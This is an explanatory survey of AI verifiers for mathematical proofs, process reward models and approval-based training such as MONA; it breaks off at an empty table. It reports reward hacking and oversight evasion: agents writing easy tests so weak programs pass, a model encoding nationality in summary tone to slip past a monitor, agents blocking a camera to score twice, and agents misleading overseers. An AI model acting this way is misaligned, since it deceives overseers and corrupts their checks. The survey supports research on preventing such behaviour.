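Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, found that they could adjust strictness inside a model. They had noticed that a judge's written check of a step often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. They suspected that the model was already leaning towards accepting or rejecting the step at the blank line before each check, where its internal state is a long list of numbers. To test this, they had a model judge faulty solutions 16 times each, and kept those where it sometimes found the error and sometimes passed everything. They then calculated

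d = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a wrong acceptance

Adding a multiple of d to the state at every blank line made the judge stricter. In one set of *ProcessBench* problems, the model Qwen3-8B then passed up to a third fewer faulty solutions as error-free. A similar adjustment toward leniency cut false alarms by up to 56.5%.

Each adjustment, when applied to every solution, reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other. The researchers therefore trained a small program to guess from the judge's internal state whether a solution was right, and used that guess to choose the direction of the adjustment. On Hard2Verify, a specially trained judge then identified the first wrong step in 37.3% of faulty solutions, up from 28.5%, and passed 81.0% of flawless ones, up from 76.2%. The judge apparently had information about correctness in its internal state that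 it had not used in its verdicts.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as judges of olympiad proofs. One prompt, which demanded strict step-by-step grading, made the models reject many correct proofs. The smaller models came within about 10% of the leading ones in accuracy, but changed their verdicts more often when judging the same proof again.

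Naik and colleagues found two common reasons why judges missed errors. Some judges repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it, and others filled a gap in the proof without mentioning it. One remedy was to ask the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The model gpt-oss-120b found the known error in 137 of 140 faulty proofs with at least one of 12 sets of instructions, and in 108 with the strictest set alone. The researchers had tuned the instructions on those same proofs, and some sets produced many false alarms. Even so, a lack of mathematical knowledge does not fully explain why the model usually missed these errors.

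### Repeated checks and smaller pieces

Whether judging the same work several times helps depends on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw on each independent attempt. Over eight attempts, it has only a 6% chance of noticing the flaw in a majority of them, but a 94% chance of noticing it at least once. However, rejecting work after a single objection also rejects more good work. A good proof with a 5% chance of rejection per attempt has a 34% chance of being rejected over eight attempts.

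Majority voting did little to raise catch rates on Hard2Verify. In the strictness study, Zhou and colleagues found that the trained judge's catch rate stayed at about 28% with a majority vote among eight attempts. Voting had not reduced the pathologists' overly mild diagnoses of skin biopsies either.

Kong and colleagues had more success with a judge that checked each proof eight times and accepted it only if it passed every time. On 94 proofs kept out of its training, this rule raised the share of flawed proofs it caught from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of good proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. The researchers had trained the judge on about 2,000 expert assessments and some repaired proofs. It did better than GPT-5.5, although the model it was trained from could prove only 27% of undergraduate theorems and 17% of doctoral ones. But its training included other proofs of the test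 problems, so it might do worse on unfamiliar problems.

Longer reasoning can also improve how well a model judges steps. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's step-judging score from 61.5 to 74.6 by letting it reason longer. Majority voting among short attempts hardly helped a smaller version of the same model.

Barkallah and colleagues rewrote proofs as short parts with explicit assumptions so that a judge could check them in pieces. GPT-5.4 mini, a small 2026 model, flagged about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify at least once in eight attempts, with or without the rewriting. That is a larger share than GPT-5 caught in one attempt, but eight attempts also produce more false alarms. The rewriting reduced the number of correct steps flagged per proof by 28%. Each check stayed about the same length however long the proof was, so the rewriting probably helps by giving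 the judge less to keep track of.

The judges still missed many errors in research mathematics. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts on papers that their authors had later corrected. Barkallah and colleagues also tried the stronger GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In one attempt, it found 54% of these errors when it read each proof whole and 66% when it checked the parts. About three quarters of its objections were sound with either method.

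### Recognising facts

Many steps depend on knowing a fact rather than following an argument. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to answer collapsed, while their ability to check answers faded more slowly.

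Next, the researchers trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old answer too. A judge trained this way could approve a step that relies on an outdated fact, even if it would not have made that mistake itself.

Davidson and colleagues saw a similar gap in GPT-5.4 with basketball scores from around 2013. It could state the right score about 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose the model judges two scores for the same game separately, and one of them is correct. If its errors are independent, it will accept only the correct score 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). The rest of the time, it will accept both or neither. More reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 a better judge of facts overall, perhaps because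 reasoning can't recover an old basketball score.

### What carries over to people

Some of these results probably apply to people too, because they depend on the work being judged rather than on the judge. A person who checks a proof by looking for contradictions and slips will also miss an error that a strong performer has built into a consistent argument. Someone who gets the wrong answer to a problem may reject a correct solution, which is one reason to give human graders a worked solution. People can also recognise things they can't recall, such as a name on a list, and Davidson and colleagues note that psychologists have long studied this difference.

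What people flag also depends on their instructions, as it did for the code reviewers in the security experiment. But weak models may pass almost everything because of how companies train them, and there is no reason to expect people who are weak at mathematics to catch errors at the same rate. People's judging may also improve at a different level of ability.

People can also improve their judgment in ways that these tests don't capture. Scrub nurses can learn from the operations they watch, and a reviewer who is unsure about a step can spend an afternoon on it or ask a colleague. The judge model that Kong and colleagues trained on expert assessments is roughly like the nurses, but most models in these studies had no special training as judges.

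The experts who labelled Hard2Verify had the official solutions and could use software and language models. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many of the problems these experts could have solved alone, so we can't use their labels to learn how people's ability to judge solutions depends on their ability to solve the problems. An experiment could test this by having people attempt a random half of the problems and judge solutions to the other half. Each person's results on the first half would give a rough estimate of how well they could have solved the second half, which they would judge without having attempted it.

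## Training models on judgments of each step

A judge that misses many bad steps can still help a model improve. If the judge usually scores good solutions higher than bad ones, a developer can use its scores to choose between the model's solutions or to train the model.

To make a process reward model, a developer has a language model write solutions, collects a verdict on whether each step is correct, and trains a second model to predict the verdicts. The second model then estimates the probability that each step of a new solution is correct. The developer can use these scores to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions, which doesn't change the model that wrote them. The scores can also serve as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

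### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school word problems. The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people check solutions with right answers for faulty steps. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
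|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating people's written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| By imitating people's written solutions | Judge trained on people's verdicts on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps made little difference to the number of wrong answers, but it made bad reasoning much less common among right answers. For example, when asked how many face masks someone uses in two days, a model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

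The figures in the last column are rough, because labellers often disagreed about solutions with right answers (kappa = 0.34). In the top row, the figure is 7.9% if both labellers had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough.

The judge trained on final answers learned only to predict, after each step, whether the answer would be right. But its predictions matched people's verdicts on the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used such a judge to train the performer, the rate of faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human verdicts on steps. They warn that these results may not carry over to other fields, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to the right answer.

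Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and about 80 times as many labels. They did not train the performer, so their result concerns only choosing between solutions. They scored each solution by multiplying the judge's probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them is at 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.17.

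The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than a majority vote or a judge trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

These two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, which could have caused some of the gap. The researchers therefore trained small judges on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better at every amount of data they tried. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw little difference in final answers because it had so few step labels.

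Neither team reports whether its labellers could have solved the problems. Uesato's labellers saw a full reference solution beside the model's and looked for the model's first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. This definition combines whether a step is correct in itself with whether it helps solve the problem. To qualify, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and only 21 of 91 candidates joined the project.

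Lightman's labellers were given only the final answer to each problem, and their screening test also measured their ability to judge solutions rather than solve problems. About 86% of the solutions they labelled reached a wrong answer, so a labeller who compared the last line with the correct answer usually knew there was a mistake to find. I therefore don't think these labels show how well people can judge steps in a problem that nobody has solved.

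### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did without them in *Math-Shepherd*. They had a language model continue from each step eight times and checked the final answers. A step gets a "hard" label of good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. Its "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions with this method and trained a judge on the hard labels. Using the judge's scores as rewards raised a small model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an outcome judge's scores.

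But a continuation label depends on who continues. In the fraction problem that Lightman's labellers saw, the solver reaches 5x = 2(3x − 7) and now has to multiply out the right-hand side. Suppose one solver does this correctly and another forgets to double the 7. A strong model and a weak model each continue eight times from both lines, with these invented results:

| Next line | Strong model continues | Weak model continues |
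|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x − 14 (correct) | 8 of 8 right | 2 of 8 right |
| 5x = 6x − 7 (wrong) | 6 of 8 right | 0 of 8 right |

The strong model often detects that its answer doesn't fit the problem and goes back to correct the mistake, so both lines get a hard label of "good" from it. The wrong line gets a soft label of 0.75 with the strong model, higher than the 0.25 the correct line gets with the weak model.

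A line's contribution is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. If the strong model succeeds every time from 5x = 2(3x − 7), the correct line contributes 0 and the wrong line −0.25. If the weak model succeeds once in eight attempts from there, the contributions are +0.125 and −0.125. Unlike these contributions, a line's local correctness does not depend on which model continues the solution.

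Chance also causes labeling errors. If a model succeeds 25% of the time after a correct step, there is a 10% chance that all eight continuations will fail and the step will be labeled as bad. These errors should be most common on hard problems.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared judges trained on three kinds of label. They tested how well each judge found the first wrong step in *ProcessBench* solutions and how often, given eight solutions, it chose one with the right final answer.

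| Source of the labels | Number of labelled solutions | *ProcessBench* score | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (Lightman's data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the least data, but the worst at choosing right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote scored 66.2%, higher than all three judges. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed order to the performer often reaching right answers through faulty steps. A judge that rejects such solutions scores lower when only the answer counts.

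On *ProcessBench* solutions of this kind, a judge trained on Lightman's labels found the error 38% of the time on average, and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found it 4% of the time. On the hardest *ProcessBench* problems, the judge trained on the 860,000 continuation-labelled solutions passed only 54% of the flawless solutions, compared with 86% for the judge trained on human labels. One would expect this if many correct steps had been labelled as bad.

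To fix this, the team kept a solution only when the continuations and a language model's verdict agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's verdicts. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the model that did very well on *ProcessBench* but very poorly on Hard2Verify, was trained using the same filtering.

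Later work deals with the same weaknesses. *SCAN* (2025) uses a measure of confidence to study the noise in continuation labels and tries to make training less sensitive to it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that labels are too high when the continuing model corrects earlier mistakes, so better models may produce worse labels. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores a step by the chance of a right final answer from that point, which continuations do measure, rather than by whether the step is correct.

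### What final results reveal about steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, the results of whole attempts reveal nearly enough about which steps were good to make labeling each step unnecessary. Suppose each step earns a hidden number of points, and a researcher sees only the total for each attempt. Comparing attempts that share steps helps the researcher work out how much each step is worth. If steps A and B together earn five points, and A and C earn three, then B is worth two more than C.

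The researcher can look for the step values that best fit all the recorded totals, then train a performer on them as if people had supplied them. When these values are used to predict another performer's average total, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and n is the number of recorded attempts. N is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and δ is the chance that the limit does not hold. C compares how often the new performer takes a given step in a given situation with how often the recorded performer took it, dividing the first by the second. It is the largest such ratio over all situations and steps.

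C matters most. Suppose the recorded performer tossed a coin between two options at each of 20 steps, and a new performer always takes the first option. The new performer chooses the first option twice as often at each step, so C is 2. But it produces the full sequence of 20 first options about a million (2²⁰) times as often. Many researchers had assumed that the amount of data needed would depend on this much larger number.

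The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situations. When a language model writes text, the situation is usually everything written so far, so two attempts that have differed once never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially as large as the ratio for whole sequences. The result is therefore least reassuring for language models, the models that prompted the question. It also requires that the points for each step add up to the total score, that the true scoring rule is among those under consideration, and that the attempts were recorded in advance.

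*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares learning from only a total score for each attempt with learning from a label on each step. If the total is the sum of the step scores, learning from totals takes about H times as many attempts, where H is the number of steps, and no method can avoid this. If the task succeeds only when every step succeeds, the number of attempts may have to grow as 2^H.

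One bad step can ruin many proofs and programs. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right option and one wrong one. Random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about which steps were wrong. If every step were judged, a single attempt would reveal the right option at all 20.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that learn by trial and error. They found that these models, too, can often learn from final results alone, but they also constructed a two-step task in which this takes exponentially more attempts than learning from feedback on each step.

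A judge can also learn about steps from final results, as in Uesato's experiment. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens when the judge learns to predict results accurately and the results depend closely on whether the steps are correct. If a performer can often succeed despite bad steps, a judge can predict success without noticing them.

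Jia and colleagues also prove that, when developers use continuations to reward steps, they should reward each step's contribution and not the chance of success after it. Take a two-step task in which a model of modest ability provides the continuations:

- After option X, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and nobody could do better.
- After option Y, the model succeeds only 10% of the time, because it usually misses the right second step. A performer that takes that step always succeeds.

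If the reward is the chance of success after each step, X earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 over the two steps, and Y followed by the right second step earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The performer therefore learns to choose X and fails 40% of the time. If the reward is each step's contribution, the chance of success after the first step cancels out of the total, as in the performance difference lemma. If the chance of success at the start is v, X earns 0.6 − v and Y earns 1 − v, so the performer learns to choose Y.

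### Learning to please the judge

Even with the right kind of reward, training rewards the performer whenever the judge accepts a wrong solution. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. If the performer solves a problem 20% of the time, about 96% of the accepted solutions are correct. If it solves a harder problem 0.1% of the time, only about 8% are. Training on these would mostly teach the performer to write the kind of wrong solution that this judge accepts, and the judge would then accept more than 1% of wrong solutions.

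How a developer adds up the scores can create another loophole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests rewarding each step with log q, where q is the judge's probability that the step is correct. If the reward were q itself, five steps at 0.98 would total 4.9 and ten would total 9.8, so the performer could raise its score by padding its solution with easy lines. With log q, every extra step lowers the total a little, which stops the padding. But it may also encourage the performer to leave out lines that the judge would doubt.

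*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scores can reward fluent solutions that reach wrong answers. Its method subtracts the wrong solutions' average score from each wrong solution's score. If three wrong solutions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards for reasoning become +0.1, 0 and −0.1. One wrong solution can still get a higher reward than another, but their average reward for reasoning is zero, however convincing they sound. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics tests, but it works only when a program can check which final answers are wrong.

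Human judges make mistakes too. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model for human approval made people approve of its answers more often but did not make the answers correct more often.

### Final answers and proofs

These risks help explain why developers turned to final answers for training reasoning models. A program can compare millions of answers with a key at almost no cost, and a fluent argument can't make it accept a wrong number. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that using a learned judge to score steps brings back the opportunities for cheating that these checks had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes using step scores as the main reward as risky. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, presents learned judges as a supplement to outcome checks.

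Rewarding final answers also worked very well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) report that it took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores within a year in major competitions that grade only the final answer. But these models still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted obviously flawed proofs from other models. A proof usually has no final answer to check against a key, so the team at the Chinese company DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning.

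Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Researchers then trained a judge to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. The judge gave one score to the whole proof, but it had to find the bad steps to justify a low score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores.

This reward also had a loophole, since a judge assessing a flawed proof could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing a fault. The team therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported faults were real, which is easier than finding them. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the first judge's reports, as measured by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

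The team then trained a performer to write proofs that the first judge would score highly and to assess its own work honestly. As the performer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the judge needed new training examples. For each new proof, the team ran the first judge many times and had the second judge check the faults it reported. The proof counted as correct if no run found a fault that the second judge confirmed. By the last two rounds, this process had replaced human labelling entirely. A mistake that every run missed would have earned the performer a reward, though *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

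Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs, so its competition results did not depend on the judge used to train it. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. To get these results, it wrote at least 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. A fallible judge can therefore help train a much better model, at least when developers keep improving the judge and can run many checks.

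For proofs in Lean, a program can check each step, so no model has to be trained to do it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses these checks as rewards, alongside a reward for completing the proof. From each step's reward, the method subtracts the average result of several attempts at the same theorem. If a valid step counts as 1, an invalid one as 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, a valid step earns +0.75 and an invalid one −0.25. If six succeed, they earn +0.25 and −0.75, so the penalty for an invalid step is larger on easier theorems. Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, which is one reason to keep the reward for completing it.

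## Training agents on approval of single actions

An agent rewarded for final results has an incentive to interfere with how those results are measured. For instance, if it is rewarded for passing tests that it writes itself, it may learn to write easy ones. Rewarding good steps as well does not remove this incentive, because the final result still affects the reward. Some researchers therefore propose rewarding each action only for how useful an overseer judges it to be before the outcome is known.

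### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh rarely has to give any and can oversee many agents at once.

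Hugh has to estimate each action's contribution, which requires foreseeing its consequences, but he does not have to think of the action himself or plan the steps after it.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give a detour 0.9 and driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

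An agent that wants Hugh to be pleased at the end may find that deceiving him works best. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) explains that approval direction is meant to prevent this by having Arthur, the approval-directed agent, go by what Hugh thinks of the plan now, before anyone has deceived him. Hugh would presumably object to a plan to deceive him, but this protects him only if he can tell what the plan is.

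Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions can be no better than "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could find better ones.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where myopic means short-sighted. They designed it to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA deals with hacks that take at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

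Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + expected total of later rewards.

MONA replaces the second part:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer rates how useful it is likely to be, without seeing what comes of it.
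3. The training program makes the action more or less likely in future, according to the immediate reward plus this rating.
4. The agent takes its next action, and nothing that happens from then on changes the credit for the first.

Process supervision scores each step, as MONA does. MONA never passes later rewards back to earlier steps, but developers often combine process supervision with ordinary reinforcement learning, which does.

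Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates the tests, and the reward for the program is the share of tests it passes. With these invented numbers, easy tests earn more in total:

| First step | Overseer's rating of the tests | Share of tests the program passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

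Ordinary reinforcement learning compares total rewards, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA compares only the overseer's ratings of the tests, 0.8 for thorough ones and 0.7 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write thorough tests and then the best program it can. The overseer doesn't have to realise that easy tests are a trick, as long as she doesn't prefer them. If she rated them 0.85, perhaps because they looked tidier, the MONA agent would also learn to write easy tests.

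### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards for each.

In the first setting, which resembled the example above, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests the researchers had kept back.

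In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

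The ordinary agent scored well above that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, so that the rewarded decision was to accept, the agent wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that her expenses left "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

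The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera. An agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so after MONA training.

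The approval in this game came from a program that had already worked out the intended way to play, so the result shows that MONA works with excellent foresight, but not that a person could supply it. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look some steps ahead itself to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps that let it do the task without blocking the camera, because they knew how many steps the trick took. A developer usually would not know this.

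The overseers in the first two settings were far from perfect, which is more encouraging. But those tasks had only two steps, and the second step had its own reward, so the overseers had little to foresee.

MONA stopped working when the approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to it. Developers who use MONA therefore can't rate actions automatically from continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* did for mathematics.

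### A learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with approval from two trained models. One predicted the chance that an action belonged to intended play, and the other predicted the chance that it belonged to camera-blocking play. The approval was the first chance minus the second.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Played as intended |
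|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows are the MONA team's released results, so they are not an independent replication. In the third row, the agent did not cheat, but it also rarely did the task. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and tried most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or discovered how to cheat.

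### Moves the overseer would reject

In the second game of the program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. An overseer would have rated it low, and winning the game would not have changed that rating. The same could happen to Fischer's bishop move if the overseer saw only that it left the queen under attack.

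AlphaGo could safely learn from results because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success is flawed, a strange action that earns a high reward may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw. Training with MONA gives up both kinds of action, so it makes sense only where undetected exploits would do more harm than brilliant actions would do good.

By the greedy-choice argument, an agent would play as well as possible if its overseer rated every action perfectly. A real overseer may know only how likely she would be to succeed if she took over after each action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with those ratings the agent does at least as well as she would. It can do better because it can find good actions she would not have thought of.

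An agent trained on approval of single actions may miss plans that only it could carry out. Suppose the overseer of a game-playing agent would win 60% of the time after move A and 40% after move B, while the agent would win 90% of the time after B. If she rates the moves by her own chances of winning, the agent learns to play A. To rate B higher, she would have to know how well the agent could play after it.

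The guarantee also requires accurate ratings, because small errors can add up over a long task. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network to predict Stockfish's ratings of moves, but it remained weaker than Stockfish.

### Who has to predict the consequences?

The researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that this kind of training puts too much work on the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent if the email helped. With short-sighted training, she has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have arrived years or decades later if its developers had needed to understand the merits of each move before rewarding it.

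Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to reward one action. He did not want to leave this prediction to an agent whose idea of a good outcome might differ from ours. He also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because it could be a person and several AI models that can take their time.

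Shah also suggested that the overseer could watch a whole attempt before rating each action in it. Ngo objected that if a series of actions misled the overseer about the result, she would rate them all highly, and the agent would learn to mislead her. The loan experiment with the frozen copy later showed a similar effect. MONA does not allow approval that is given after watching the whole attempt. For agents that use computers, Shah now recommends showing the overseer only the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click.

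Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay that predates MONA, expects the burden on the overseer to be very heavy. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question, but the overseer can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. The agent is trying only to get a high rating from her, so she must pick out the one useful proposal among perhaps a million that look much like it. If she wrongly approved one in 1,000 of the useless proposals, she would approve about 1,000 useless ones for every useful one.

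Byrnes concludes that the project would go much worse than if the overseer did it herself. This is compatible with the proof that the agent does at least as well as she would, because the proof assumes that her ratings are accurate in every situation. Byrnes argues that someone who hasn't done the earlier work will not rate the next step accurately. I think he is right about long projects in which most of the knowledge stays with the agent. The objection is weaker for tasks like booking a restaurant, where the screen shows nearly everything that matters. Shah points out that if the overseer approves a click on the wrong link, she can approve going back at the next step. The agent may be inefficient, but it should still make the booking.

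### Can single steps still fool the overseer?

MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues cite a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that one-step tricks are usually easier to notice and less harmful than multi-step ones, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

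Byrnes expects agents to learn to write increasingly persuasive explanations of their proposals, and eventually false ones where the overseer can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than agents learning to seize power.

Ngo doubted that short-sighted training would prevent even long-term manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda she imagines may sway her. If she predicts it only vaguely, she won't be able to judge other long plans either, such as one that depends on which bolts a rocket will need in several months.

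He also showed that short-sighted training is not what makes the agent safe. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's rating of action a in situation s. A developer can turn the ratings into ordinary rewards with

R = M(s, a) − the highest M(s′, a′) available in the next situation s′.

In the programming example, thorough tests then earn 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and easy tests earn 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3. The reward for the program stays the same because no step follows it. The totals are 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for thorough tests and −0.3 + 1.0 = 0.7 for easy ones, which match the overseer's original ratings. An agent trained on these totals in the ordinary way would also write thorough tests. Any protection must therefore come from how the overseer decides her ratings.

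Shah accepted this but saw no reason to convert the ratings, since the agent would then have to work out what the overseer had already told it. He thought the advantage of approval was that small mistakes in it rarely encourage disasters, while small mistakes in a reward can. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles because this earned points. A person rating each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that someone watching that closely could also have corrected the reward.

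They agreed that an agent trained this way may still think about the distant future. It has to predict long-term consequences whenever the overseer's rating depends on them, and Byrnes worries that it could come to want some of those consequences for itself. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step tricks but does not guarantee that an agent won't use them.

### Helping the overseer

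The overseer's judgment limits what the agent can do, so helping the overseer judge better lets the agent do more. Christiano suggests giving Hugh, the overseer, assistants, powerful computers and far more time per decision than he would have if he did the task himself. Hugh could also judge smaller decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program examines rather than which move it finally chooses. The combined result of these decisions might then be better than anything he could understand as a whole. Arthur, the agent, could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

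Farquhar and colleagues compare six ways to produce the approval, listed here from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
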